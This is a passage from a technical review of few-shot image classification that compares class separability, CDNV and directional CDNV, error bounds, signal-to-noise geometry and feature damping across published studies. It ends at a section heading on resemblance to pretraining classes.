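The paper also uses the class averages to pick promising classes for fine-tuning. For six-class subsets, it names ship, truck, bird, automobile and airplane, and says that the best subset includes them. This contradicts its own results, in which the best subset is bird, cat, deer, dog, horse and ship. That subset contains only two of the five promising classes, while a random set of six would contain three on average. The picks matched slightly better for training from scratch, where three of the four promising classes (deer, frog, horse and cat) appeared in the best subset, compared with 2.4 expected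 by chance.

The order theory suggests why class averages fail at this. Two classes with high averages may help to separate the same pairs, so including both gains little. Baena and colleagues acknowledge that a framework built on single pairs may miss such interactions. The results for individual pairs are easier to interpret. The cat/dog head separated the fewest pairs and the airplane/bird head the most. A boundary between cats and dogs probably relies on details that do not help to tell a ship from a truck.

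### Does the count predict few-shot accuracy?

The 2-way 1-shot tests on easy and hard pairs compare separability with accuracy. Baena and colleagues chose the pairs with ResNet-50, which had already been trained on mini-ImageNet's test classes, but ran the tasks with other encoders trained only on the pretraining classes. The table gives nearest-class-mean accuracy in per cent, over 10,000 tasks per entry. CIFAR-FS and FC100 are few-shot benchmarks built from CIFAR-100.

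| Benchmark | Most separable pairs | Least separable pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-ImageNet | 94 ± 12 | 86 ± 12 | 87 ± 11 |
| CIFAR-FS | 87 ± 11 | 83 ± 15 | 85 ± 14 |
| FC100 | 74 ± 10 | 68 ± 14 | 70 ± 15 |
| tieredImageNet | 95 ± 7 | 94 ± 7 | 95 ± 7 |

The plus-or-minus figures are almost certainly standard deviations over tasks, although the paper calls them 95% confidence intervals. With 10,000 tasks, a confidence interval of ±12 points for the average would require single-task accuracies to have a standard deviation of about 600 points, which is impossible because the maximum is 50. If the figures are standard deviations, the interval for the average is about ±0.24 points, so the 8-point gap on mini-ImageNet is not due to which tasks were sampled. The gap may still be specific to these classes, because all the tasks draw on the 190 pairs that 20 classes can form.

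On mini-ImageNet, the least separable pairs scored only 1 point below the average for all pairs, while the most separable scored 7 points above it. The count therefore identified easy pairs but hardly any hard ones, and on tieredImageNet it identified neither. This may be because, with 61,425 heads, nearly every new pair has at least one that separates it, so the count no longer distinguishes between pairs.

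Baena and colleagues list the hardest pairs as crab and ants, lion and bus, and Siberian husky and Dalmatian. They attribute these pairs to mini-ImageNet in the text but to tieredImageNet in a figure caption. The text is probably right, since mini-ImageNet's new classes include ant, king crab, lion, school bus and malamute, a breed that looks much like a husky. The two dogs are obviously easy to confuse. Baena and colleagues explain the confusion between lion and bus by the backgrounds of the images, which are often grass for both classes.

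A more basic limitation is that the count uses all the labelled images, often hundreds per class. It measures whether a good boundary exists, not whether a classifier can find one from a few examples. Suppose two classes scatter with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of 512 directions, and their means are $4\sigma$ apart. The best hyperplane misclassifies 2.3% of images, so the pair counts as separable even at a tolerance of 0.025. A nearest-class-mean classifier with five labelled images per class would misclassify about 30%, because small errors in the estimated means add up over 512 directions. Real features vary mostly along fewer directions, so the increase in error is usually smaller, but separability doesn't measure it. Measures that compare the spread within classes to the distance between them, such as class-distance normalized variance (CDNV), can reflect it.

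### Which layer separates new classes best

Every layer of a network produces features, and an earlier layer might separate new classes better than the last one. Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024), in *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, looked for the best layer in six pretrained networks. They fine-tuned each network on 15 classes and measured how well five other classes separated at each layer. They did this separately for CIFAR-100 and for Chinese calligraphy, where the classes are the calligraphers. The five unseen CIFAR-100 classes were all flowers (sunflower, tulip, orchid, poppy and rose), because the networks were pretrained on ImageNet-1K, which has almost no flower classes. One exception is an orchid, the yellow lady's slipper.

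Their main index involves no training on labels. K-means sorts the images into clusters, and the index measures how closely the clusters match the true classes, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). They also trained a linear probe on 500 labelled images of the unseen classes and tested it on 360 more. The table shows the range across the six networks, each at its best layer.

| Dataset and index | 15 fine-tuning classes | 5 unseen classes |
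|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, clustering | 0.71–0.84 | 0.04–0.26 |
| CIFAR-100, linear probe | 0.92–0.96 | 0.67–0.90 |
| Calligraphy, clustering | 0.80–0.97 | 0.50–0.78 |
| Calligraphy, linear probe | 0.95–0.99 | 0.93–0.97 |

In Dyballa and colleagues' experiments, a linear probe on ViT's features classified 90% of the flowers correctly, against 20% for guessing, although the same features scored only 0.26 for clustering. This contradicts their conclusion, based on the low clustering scores, that the features would not be useful for a class missing from training. Clustering works only if the classes are the most prominent grouping in the data, whereas a probe needs only a boundary, which is also what Baena and colleagues count. However, the probe had about 100 labelled images per class, so its 90% is not a few-shot result.

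The layer that best separated unseen classes differed between networks. It was in the first third of ViT's layers but at the end of Swin, which is also a transformer. A network's best layer was usually the same on both datasets, so Dyballa and colleagues concluded that architecture determines which layer is best.

Later work also points to the data. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on every layer of one vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. When they fine-tuned the network on the target dataset, the last layers were best. Without fine-tuning, the last layers became worse the more the target images differed from the pretraining images. A larger study by some of the same researchers, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, covered 15 vision models and 18 datasets. The best features most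 often came from the final layer, though usually from inside it rather than from its output. The gain from choosing the best place in the network grew with the difficulty of the dataset (rank correlation 0.87). For a DINOv2 model, it was 0.1 points on flowers and 8.4 on doodles. These gains are upper limits because the researchers chose the best place by its test accuracy.

Dyballa and colleagues also fine-tuned their networks for 500 epochs on just 15 classes, which probably specialised the last layers for those classes. Their results are therefore weak evidence about which layer works best in a pretrained encoder used without further fine-tuning.

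Fine-tuning on some classes can improve the features for others. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned classifiers on about half of their classes in a new image style, such as sketches. The networks' accuracy on the remaining classes fell by 15 to 40 points, but nearest-class-mean accuracy on those classes rose. The features had improved, and accuracy fell because the final layer had become biased towards the fine-tuning classes. Mai and colleagues studied classes already seen in pretraining, so their result may not carry over to new ones. They also found that adaptive optimisers can damage the features when their settings are badly chosen. Dyballa and colleagues used such an optimiser, which may account for part of the weakness on the flowers.

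Baena and colleagues found that fine-tuning can either reduce or increase the number of separable class pairs. For ResNet-50 fine-tuned on four-class subsets of CIFAR-10, they fitted the line $\text{after} = 0.73 \times \text{before} + 0.89$, which predicts that 30 separable pairs would fall to about 23. For fine-tuning on sets of 60 bird species from CUB-200, the fitted line predicts an increase at every possible starting count. Fine-tuning on many related classes may improve the features for similar classes, while fine-tuning on a few unrelated classes may make them less general.

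### Predicting the accuracy of a single task

Someone with a real few-shot task has no spare labelled images for computing separability. Bontonou and colleagues examined what that person could still predict. For one fixed encoder, accuracy on 10,000 random 5-way 5-shot tasks from mini-ImageNet ranged from 55.6% to 98%, with a standard deviation of 5.85 points. The standard deviation fell to 2.02 points when they kept the classes fixed and changed only the labelled images, so the choice of images accounted for about an eighth of the variance.

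To explain why some classes are harder, they first used all the images of each class. For every pair of classes, they built a graph linking images with similar features, then used an algorithm to divide it into communities of closely linked images. The pair's overlap score is the average entropy of the class labels within communities. It is 0 if every community contains only one class, and 1 if both classes are equally common in every community. A community that is 90% ants and 10% crabs contributes 0.47. The total overlap among a task's five classes correlated at 0.84 with the error of a logistic regression classifier.

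Some of the overlaps match the hardest pairs that Baena and colleagues found. King crab overlaps with ant, and the mammals overlap with one another. Bontonou and colleagues trace many overlaps to the pretraining classes. For instance, golden retriever and malamute both share features with saluki, a dog breed in the pretraining data.

They then tested measures that need few labels or none. The best measure with only labelled images was the final training loss of the logistic regression, though it predicted accuracy much less well at one shot than at five. With only unlabelled images, the best was the Davies–Bouldin score, which compares the spread of clusters with the distance between their centres. With both, the best was the classifier's confidence, based on the probability it gives the most likely class for each unlabelled image.

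A useful measure must also work on classes that were not used to calibrate it. Bontonou and colleagues split the 20 new classes in half. They used one half to set a threshold for flagging hard tasks, defined as those with accuracy below 80%, and then applied that threshold to the other half.

| Measure | Hard tasks flagged, calibration half | Hard tasks flagged, other half | Easy tasks flagged, calibration half | Easy tasks flagged, other half |
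|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 81% | 45% | 29% | 14% |
| Davies–Bouldin score | 81% | 95% | 30% | 64% |
| Confidence | 81% | 76% | 16% | 18% |

Only the threshold for confidence carried over. The paper's text swaps its last two figures, 76% and 18%. When confidence was used directly to predict accuracy, the average error was 2.40 points, compared with 4.14 for always guessing the average accuracy. This improvement requires unlabelled images from the same classes, 30 per class in the threshold test.

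Bendou, Gripon and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model for Predicting Generalization in Few-Shot Classification*, retested the Davies–Bouldin score on six datasets, this time computed from the few labelled images. The score was competitive only on mini-ImageNet and failed on new domains. They did not test the confidence measure. Their own method models each class as a normal distribution. For two classes with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction and means a distance $r$ apart, the predicted error is $1-\Phi(r/2\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

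The difficulty is that a few examples make classes look farther apart than they are. Bendou and colleagues show that if $\hat r$ is the distance between the averages of $k$ images per class, then

$$E[\hat r^2] = r^2 + \frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_a + \Sigma_b)}{k},$$

where the trace term is the total variance of the two classes. In the earlier example with 512 directions, five images per class and means $4\sigma$ apart, the estimated distance would be about $15\sigma$ and the predicted error practically zero. Subtracting the extra term corrects the bias, though the estimate still varies a lot from one sample to the next. With the correction, the method beat leave-one-out cross-validation, which repeatedly trains without one image per class and tests on those images, when there were ten or fewer images per class. Without it, the results were poor.

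Cross-validation is itself a weak baseline. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Shimabucoro, Hospedales and Gouk, 2023) tested four standard ways of estimating accuracy from the support set, with five few-shot methods on three benchmarks. In 5-way 5-shot tasks, every combination had at least a 50% chance of being wrong by more than 10%. The best estimator, 5-fold cross-validation, was close on average (64.0% against a true average of 66.1% for one method on mini-ImageNet), but its errors on single tasks were much larger. The estimates also ranked methods poorly on a given task, with a correlation of at most about 0.4 with the true rankings.

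## Within-class spread, distance between classes and few-shot error

A few labelled images give only a rough estimate of where each class lies in feature space and how widely it scatters. Researchers studying an encoder usually have hundreds of images per class, so they can measure both and then estimate how often a nearest-class-mean classifier will make errors if it learns from only a few of those images. The error rate depends on the distance between the class means and on the directions in which the classes scatter. Scatter along the line between the class means causes errors however many labelled images there are, while scatter in other directions matters mainly when there are few.

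### Two ratios of spread to distance

Let $d$ be the distance between the means of classes $i$ and $j$, and let $v_i$ be the total variance of class $i$, the average squared distance of its feature vectors from their mean. The class-distance normalized variance (CDNV) of the pair is

$$V_{ij} = \frac{v_i + v_j}{d^2}.$$

The total variance adds up the variance in every direction. Photographs of herons may differ in background, lighting and pose, and much of that variation may have nothing to do with what separates herons from cranes. Directional CDNV leaves it out. If $s_i^2$ is the variance of class $i$ along the line that joins the two means, then

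$$\tilde V_{ij} = \frac{s_i^2}{d^2}.$$

Only the class of the test image appears in the numerator, so $\tilde V_{ij}$ and $\tilde V_{ji}$ can differ.

Papers define CDNV in slightly different ways. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025), which introduced the directional version, puts only one class's variance in the numerator of ordinary CDNV. The sum above is the form used in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti, 2026). When two classes have equal variance, the 2026 definition gives a CDNV twice as large for the same features.

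### The error when the class means are known

Suppose the classifier knows both class means exactly, as it nearly would with thousands of labelled images. It then misclassifies an image of class $i$ as class $j$ if the image lies past the midpoint between the means. Let $X$ be how far the image lies from its own mean, measured along the line towards the other mean. The error is

$$P\!\left(X \ge \tfrac{d}{2}\right), \qquad E[X]=0, \quad \operatorname{Var}(X) = s_i^2 = d^2\,\tilde V_{ij}.$$

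Movement at right angles to the line changes the distance to both means equally, so it has no effect. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, says that a variable with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ exceeds $t$ with probability at most $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+t^2)$. Putting in $t = d/2$ gives a cap that holds whatever the shape of the class:

$$P(\text{error}) \le \frac{4\tilde V_{ij}}{1+4\tilde V_{ij}}.$$

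If the class is normally distributed along the line, we can calculate the error itself. The midpoint is $1/(2\sqrt{\tilde V_{ij}})$ standard deviations from the mean, and the error is the share of the distribution beyond that point.

| Directional CDNV | Cap for any distribution | Error for a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 36% |
| 1/2 | 67% | 24% |
| 1/8 | 33% | 7.9% |
| 1/16 | 20% | 2.3% |
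| 1/32 | 11% | 0.2% |

The cap is far above the error for a normal distribution because it must also hold for very unfavourable distributions. With $d=4$ and a directional CDNV of 1/16, for example, a fifth of the images could lie at the midpoint between the class means, 2 units from their own mean, and the rest half a unit from that mean on the other side. Along the line between the means, this class has mean 0 and variance 1. Its error is exactly 20% if ties count as errors, so no cap based on the variance alone can be lower.

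Directional CDNV sets a floor on the error of the nearest-class-mean rule, but other linear classifiers can do better. Suppose each class has variance 1 along the line between the class means, and this scatter has a correlation of 0.8 with scatter in a second direction. A linear classifier can use that correlation to tilt its boundary and cancel most of the scatter along the line. With means 4 apart and normal distributions, its error would be 0.04%, compared with 2.3% for the nearest-class-mean rule. Learning the right tilt takes more labelled images than learning the means.

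### The cost of estimating the means

In the 512-direction example from the discussion of separability, two normally distributed classes have variance 1 in every direction and means 4 apart. Each class has a total variance of 512, so the CDNV is $1024/16 = 64$, while the directional CDNV is $1/16$.

With one labelled image per class, the expected squared distance from a test image is 1,024 to the labelled image of its own class and 1,040 to that of the other class. The gap of 16 is an average, and it varies with the three images used, with a standard deviation of about 79, so the classifier does only a little better than guessing. Averaging more images per class reduces this variation and leaves the expected gap at 16.

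| Labelled images per class | Expected gap | Standard deviation of gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 79 | 42% |
| 10 | 16 | 22 | 24% |
| 100 | 16 | 10 | 6% |
| means known | 16 | 8 | 2.3% |

For normal classes with the same spread in every direction, the error with $m$ labelled images per class is approximately that of a known-means classifier whose directional CDNV is

$$\tilde V\left(1+\frac{V}{m}\right)\left(1+\frac{1}{2m}\right).$$

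As $m$ grows, both brackets approach 1 and only $\tilde V$ remains. The total spread enters through $V/m$, so it determines how much accuracy the classifier loses from having few examples. In this example, the directional CDNV is multiplied by 97.5 with one labelled image per class. With 64 images, which equals the value of the CDNV, the multiplier is about 2.

Reducing the number of directions from 512 to 32 lowers the CDNV from 64 to 4 and leaves the directional CDNV unchanged. The one-shot error falls from 42% to about 24%, and the ten-shot error falls from 24% to 5%. The error with unlimited shots stays at 2.3%, and only moving the class means apart or reducing the scatter along the line between them would lower it.

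Unequal spreads cause a different error, a bias toward the class with less spread. If class B has variance 1/2 in each of the 512 directions and class A still has variance 1, a test image of A has an expected squared distance of 1,024 to the labelled image of A but only 784 to that of B. The one-shot classifier therefore assigns nearly every image to B. With ten labelled images per class, it still misclassifies about 69% of A's images and only 0.2% of B's. The bias disappears as the estimated means improve, because the extra distance comes entirely from the scatter of the labelled images.

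### A bound with few labelled images

Luthra and colleagues prove a bound on few-shot error that requires no assumption about the shape of the classes beyond finite fourth moments. They start from the margin $\Delta$, the squared distance from a test image to the wrong estimated mean minus the squared distance to the right one. The classifier makes an error when $\Delta \le 0$. Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of this to the variance of $\Delta$ divided by its squared average, provided that the average is positive. For a test image of class $i$ and $m \ge 10$ labelled images per class, the result is

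$$P(i \to j) \;\le\; \frac{4\tilde V_{ij} + \left(\sqrt{E_1}+\sqrt{E_2}+\sqrt{E_3}\right)^2}{\left(1+\dfrac{v_j-v_i}{m\,d^2}\right)^2},$$

$$E_1 = \frac{4}{m}\left(V_{ij}^2+\frac{V_{ij}}{4}\right), \qquad E_2 = \frac{V_{ij}}{m}, \qquad E_3 = \frac{\Theta_{ij}+2(m-1)V_{ij}^2}{m^3}.$$

The parts have the following meanings:

- $4\tilde V_{ij}$ comes from the scatter of test images along the line between the means. It does not depend on $m$. For small values it nearly equals the known-means cap, so no bound based only on variances could have a smaller constant than 4.
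- $E_1$ covers the interaction between a test image's position and the errors in the estimated means. Those errors tilt the boundary, so scatter that would otherwise be harmless can push an image across it.
- $E_2$ covers errors in the estimated means along the line, which shift the boundary towards one class.
- $E_3$ covers differences in how far the two estimated means lie from the true ones. $\Theta_{ij}$ is the average fourth power of the distance from the class mean, added over the two classes and divided by $d^4$. It is large if a class has extreme outliers.
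- The denominator corrects for unequal variances. If the test image's class is the more spread out, the denominator is below 1 and the bound rises.

For tasks with more than two classes, the theorem sums the bounds over all the wrong classes, so the overall bound quickly becomes too loose to be useful as classes are added. If the directional CDNV is 1/32 for every pair, the first term alone is 12.5% for two classes, 50% for five and more than 100% for ten.

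The bound can also be useless for two classes. In the 512-direction example, it needs about 75,000 labelled images per class to fall below 50%, although the true error is already 6% at 100. The bound is this loose because the proof replaces the sum of the squared variances in the individual directions, on which the interaction behind $E_1$ depends, with the square of the two classes' summed variance. Here the first quantity is 1,024 and the second is about a million. They would be of similar size only if nearly all the scatter lay along one direction.

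Luthra and colleagues also apply the bound to linear probes, because the nearest-class-mean rule is linear and the best linear rule therefore cannot do worse. But a probe fitted to a few images may be far from the best linear rule.

### How self-supervised training changes the two ratios

Self-supervised training doesn't use labels to pull each class together, so Luthra and colleagues expected it to reduce variance mainly in the directions that separate classes. They tracked both ratios while training masked autoencoder, DINOv2, SimCLR and VICReg encoders from scratch on mini-ImageNet for 1,000 epochs. SimCLR and VICReg are both trained to give similar features to altered versions of the same picture.

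Directional CDNV started between 1/2 and 2 and fell to between 1/8 and 1/32. CDNV fell only modestly, and in some runs it rose for a time. The variance along the line between class means fell quickly, while the variance at right angles to that line remained large. The pattern was the same on test images and when the researchers grouped the 100 classes into ten broader ones, such as birds and dogs.

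If the classes were normally distributed, this fall would reduce the known-means error from 24–36% to 0.2–8%. CDNV would reflect almost none of the improvement. It is therefore a poor measure of how well self-supervised features can separate classes, though it still affects how many labelled images the classifier needs.

Luthra and colleagues tested the bound on published encoders, including the image-text models CLIP and SigLIP. They drew random pairs of mini-ImageNet classes, estimated each class mean from $m$ images and compared the error with the bound. The bound followed the error closely as $m$ grew, and it fell below 50%, the error of random guessing, at moderate numbers of shots. The 2025 bound stayed above 50% throughout. These encoders had CDNVs far below 64. With 100 images per class and a directional CDNV of 1/32, the new bound can be below 50% only if the CDNV is about 2 or less.

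The test covers only two-class tasks on one dataset, and the vision-only encoders had already trained on unlabelled ImageNet images of its classes.

Luthra and colleagues also explain why a good general-purpose encoder may need a large CDNV. Suppose images vary in colour and, independently, in shape. If the line from the mean of red images to the mean of blue images also pointed partly from circles to squares, red circles and red squares would lie at different places along it, which would increase the red class's variance in that direction. A small directional CDNV therefore requires the colour and shape lines to be nearly at right angles. For two balanced two-class tasks with equal distances between their means, the cosine of the angle between the lines is at most $2\sqrt{\tilde V}$, where $\tilde V$ is the directional CDNV. This limit is 0.35 when $\tilde V = 1/32$.

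They checked this on artificial images that varied independently in colour, background, shape and size. During self-supervised training, the lines for different attributes became almost perpendicular. Suppose an encoder represents $M$ independent two-way attributes in this way, each with a distance $d$ between its two means. When the task is to classify one attribute, the other $M-1$ add at least $(M-1)d^2/4$ to the variance of each class, so CDNV is at least $(M-1)/2$. With 100 attributes, CDNV would be at least 49.5, even if directional CDNV were zero for every attribute.

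### The signal-to-noise theory

A bound has to hold in the worst case, but a formula for the typical error is more useful for explaining results. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, derived one for the nearest-class-mean classifier. They treat each class as a high-dimensional ellipsoid and assume that the margin is roughly normal, since it adds up many small contributions. The error on images of class $a$ against class $b$ is then $1-\Phi(\mathrm{SNR}_a)$, where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function and

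$$\mathrm{SNR}_a = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{S + B/m}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{D\,m} + \dfrac{O_b}{m} + O_a}}.$$

The table gives the quantities in terms of variances, along with their values in the 512-direction example. Here $\lambda_k$ is the variance of class $a$ along its $k$-th principal direction, and the $\lambda_k$ add up to $v_a$.

| Quantity | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | $S = d^2/v_a$ | 1/32 |
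| Difference in radius (bias) | $B = v_b/v_a - 1$ | 0 |
| Dimension | $D = v_a^2/\sum_k \lambda_k^2$ | 512 |
| Overlap of signal with class $a$'s scatter | $O_a = d^2 s_a^2/v_a^2$ | 1/16,384 |
| Overlap of signal with class $b$'s scatter | $O_b = d^2 s_b^2/v_a^2$ | 1/16,384 |

Dividing $O_a$ by $S^2$ gives the directional CDNV, $s_a^2/d^2$, the only noise term that doesn't shrink as $m$ grows. With unlimited labelled images, the formula becomes $\mathrm{SNR}_a = 1/(2\sqrt{\tilde V})$, which gives the same error as for normally distributed classes with known means.

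CDNV leaves out dimension, which is high if the examples of a class scatter about equally in many directions and low if a few directions account for most of the scatter. For a given total variance, a higher dimension makes few-shot learning easier, because the small random differences in many directions tend to cancel out.

If we keep the variance of 1 along the line but concentrate the other 511 units of variance in only seven directions, with 73 in each, the directional CDNV is still 1/16 and the CDNV is still 64, but the dimension drops from 512 to about 7. With 100 labelled images per class, the error rises from 6% to about 37%. Two pairs of classes can therefore have the same CDNV and directional CDNV but very different few-shot errors.

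The formula above keeps only the largest terms. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2025) uses a version with one more term, which measures how much the two classes spread along the same directions. In the 512-direction example, the classes share every direction, so the extra term makes a clear difference.

| Labelled images per class | Error | 2022 formula | With shared scatter included |
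|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 37% | 40% |
| 10 | 24% | 17% | 23% |
| 100 | 6% | 4% | 6% |

Most of the remaining difference at one shot comes from terms that shrink as $1/m^2$. Kishida's student paper, *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, sets out all of these terms and simulates the move from few to many shots. The simplified theory fitted the simulations as long as errors in the estimated means dominated, but with many shots it predicted more errors than occurred.

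### Tests on networks and neural recordings

Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. They chose 1,000 concepts from the full ImageNet that were not among the network's training classes, such as coati and numbat, and used 500 images of each to measure the geometry. They then ran few-shot tasks on every pair of concepts. The nearest-class-mean classifier averaged 92.0% accuracy with one labelled image per class and 98.6% with five. With five images per class, it averaged only 56% on the features of an untrained ResNet-50 and 66% on raw pixels.

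The predicted errors were close to the measured ones for individual pairs of classes. The theory also explained why accuracy could differ greatly between the two classes in a pair. In one-shot tasks between two flowers, prairie gentian and plumbago, the classifier recognised 87% of the prairie gentians but only 44% of the plumbagos, worse than guessing. This happens when one class is much more spread out than the other and their means are close together.

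Geometry also explained why few-shot learning works better with features from later layers. In the early layers, accuracy rose mainly because dimension increased and the overlap between signal and scatter decreased. In the last few layers, the signal rose sharply, while dimension fell and overlap increased a little. The ResNet-50's output features have 2,048 numbers, but their average dimension was about 35, so the 512 equally important directions in the worked example are unrealistic for this network.

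A less accurate estimate of the class means can still produce a better boundary between classes. Sorscher and colleagues took word vectors learned from text alone and fitted a rotation, shift and scaling that mapped the names of the training classes onto their image means. They then used the mapped names of new concepts in place of image averages, which gave 93.4% accuracy, slightly better than one labelled image per class. The mapped names were further from the true class means than single images were, but the line between two mapped names tended to run in a direction along which the classes were less spread out.

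Sorscher and colleagues also tested the formula on published recordings from the brains of macaque monkeys viewing pictures of 64 computer-generated objects. They treated the activity at 168 sites in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, as a feature vector. The formula predicted the errors well, and five-shot accuracy averaged 84%. Accuracy was 69% with 88 sites in V4, an earlier visual area, and 93% with ResNet-50 on the same pictures.

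St-Yves and colleagues repeated the test with brain scans of eight people who had each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. They sorted the photographs into 12 broad categories, such as food and vehicles, and again found that the signal-to-noise ratio predicted five-shot error very accurately. Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, found a similar fit for four networks that had to recognise visual rules withheld from training, such as "all the objects have the same shape".

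These tests show that means and variances are enough to describe few-shot error, even though real classes are not ellipsoids. They do not provide a way to forecast accuracy from a few labelled images, because the researchers measured the geometry on large samples of the classes they then tested. They also do not show how the error would change if one quantity changed and the others stayed fixed. In practice the quantities tend to change together. St-Yves and colleagues found a correlation of −0.86 between average signal and average dimension across brain regions. Signal and dimension together accounted for 97% of the variation in overlap across brain regions and network layers. A training method that moves class means apart may therefore lose part of the benefit because it also lowers dimension.

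Sorscher and colleagues found that ResNet-50's training classes and the new classes have similar geometry, though the training classes have slightly more signal and less overlap. Their comparison doesn't settle whether clustering the training classes more tightly helps the new ones.

### Damping the variation that classes share

Changing the scatter directly and measuring the effect on accuracy is a stronger test of the theory. Suppose we shrink each wide direction in the seven-direction version of the example until its variance is 1. If the class means do not differ along these directions, the distance between the means stays the same, and the error with 100 labelled images per class falls from about 37% to 2.4%, almost the floor.

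The difficulty is finding the wide directions from a few labelled images. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues assume that different classes vary in partly the same ways, for example with viewpoint or background, so that each class provides information about the others. Their method, Knowledge Fermentation, leaves the encoder fixed and transforms its features as follows:

1. Subtract from each labelled feature vector the mean of its class, and pool the differences from all classes.
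2. Find the main directions of variation using half of the classes, and measure the variance along them in the other half. This avoids mistaking accidents of the sample for real variation.
3. Shrink every direction whose variance $h$ is above the median $\hat m$ by multiplying it by $\sqrt{\hat m/h}$, which brings its variance down to the median.
4. Rescale the vectors to unit length and train a linear classifier on them.

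With one labelled image per class, the differences in the first step are all zero, so there is nothing to shrink. The method then needs unlabelled images of the same classes, and it used the test images without their labels. It provisionally assigns each image to a class, uses the assignments to estimate the shared variation, shrinks the wide directions and reassigns the images, for three rounds.

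Using unlabelled examples raised average one-shot accuracy from 52.4% to 65.8% over 14 datasets and eight encoders. Four of the datasets and three of the encoders are for text. On images alone, accuracy rose from 51.9% to 64.3%.

Damping accounts for only part of this gain, because unlabelled images also improve the estimated class means. On the image tasks, the best competing method that used the same unlabelled images reached 61.7% at one shot without damping. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues separated the two effects by running their method with and without damping on 11 pairs of dataset and encoder, some of which used text. Accuracies are in per cent.

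| Labelled examples per class | Without damping | With damping | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.1 | 59.7 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 64.8 | 69.8 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 69.2 | 74.4 | 5.2 |
| 8 | 72.1 | 76.8 | 4.7 |
| 16 | 74.6 | 79.0 | 4.4 |

They also gave the damped features to five existing methods without changing their settings. Average accuracy on images rose by 3.4 to 7.6 points. Since only the features changed, this is good evidence that the shape of the scatter affects the error and isn't just correlated with it.

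The benefit was about as large at sixteen shots as at one, although the theory predicts that it would shrink as labelled images accumulate if all the damped scatter were at right angles to the lines between class means. One likely reason is that some of the shared scatter lies partly along those lines, so damping it also lowers the error floor. Another is that the method misclassifies many unlabelled examples at one shot, which worsens its estimate of the shared scatter. When the researchers supplied the true classes of the unlabelled examples, average accuracy over all shots rose from 72.0% to 81.0%.

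How much the classes have in common varies. For each class, Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues took the ten main directions of variation of all the other classes. These captured 23% of the class's own variance, compared with 36% for the class's own ten main directions and 1.5% for ten random directions. This much overlap suggests that the term for shared scatter in the signal-to-noise formula is not always negligible.

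The ratio of the two larger figures averaged 0.70 for image encoders and 0.47 for text encoders. The method tended to gain more over the best competitor that used unlabelled data when this ratio was higher (rank correlation 0.60). In simulations with 20 classes and four labelled examples of each, the version without unlabelled data beat the nearest-class-mean rule by 52.6 points when all classes scattered in the same directions, and by 1.1 points when each class scattered in its own directions.

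## How likeness to the pretraining classes affects transfer

What an encoder learned to distinguish in pretraining affects how widely new classes scatter in feature space, and in which directions. As this suggests, encoders do better on average on new classes that resemble their pretraining classes. But resemblance can also make new classes harder to tell apart, because two that resemble the same pretraining class may get nearly the same features. Some classes very unlike the pretraining data are still easy to classify.

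### What "similar" can mean

Researchers compare sets of classes by the meanings of their names, by their positions in feature space, or by the style of their images. For meanings, they usually use WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, with "malamute" under "dog" and "dog" under "carnivore". Sariyildiz and colleagues used it to order the new concepts in their benchmark by distance from ImageNet-1K. If $p(c)$ is the share of all concepts that lie under $c$, and $s$ is the narrowest category containing both $a$ and $b$, their measure (called Lin similarity) is

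$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{2\log p(s)}{\log p(a)+\log p(b)}.$$

In a hierarchy of 1,024 concepts, a dog breed with nothing below it has $p = 1/1024$. If "dog" covers 16 concepts, two breeds have a similarity of 0.6. A breed and a lorry that share only the top of the hierarchy have a similarity of 0. Each new concept gets the score of its closest match among the 1,000 training concepts.

*Understanding Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning Based on Domain Similarity and Few-Shot Difficulty* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2022) measures the similarity between the pretraining classes and the new ones using the earth mover's distance (EMD) in feature space. Each class has a weight equal to its share of the images, placed at the class mean. The EMD is the smallest average distance the weight must travel to turn the pretraining classes into the new ones, and the similarity is $e^{-0.01\,\text{EMD}}$.

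Irrelevant pretraining classes lower the similarity based on EMD, but not the similarity based on the closest match. Suppose two equally large pretraining classes are 100 units apart, and the only new class sits exactly on one of them. The closest match gives perfect similarity. The EMD is 50, because half the weight has to move 100 units, so the similarity is only 0.61. A dataset of only birds can therefore have a low EMD-based similarity to ImageNet, even though ImageNet includes dozens of bird species.

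Images can differ in style while their meaning stays the same, as with the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. Classes that are close in meaning can also have very different features, and unrelated classes can have similar ones. In *Embedding Adaptation is Still Needed for Few-Shot Learning*, Arnold and Sha (2021) grouped the ImageNet-1K classes into hierarchies using the features of three networks. On their measure of disagreement, any two of these hierarchies differed by about 2, while each differed by about 8.5 from WordNet, which is organised by meaning. Part of that gap probably comes from the shape of the trees, since their clustering method always joins two groups at a time and WordNet does not. When grouped by features, orangutan and macaque were nine steps apart, probably because their fur differs in colour and texture. Traffic light and theatre were only three steps apart, because pictures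 of both contain a lot of red.

### Why resemblance can separate new classes or merge them

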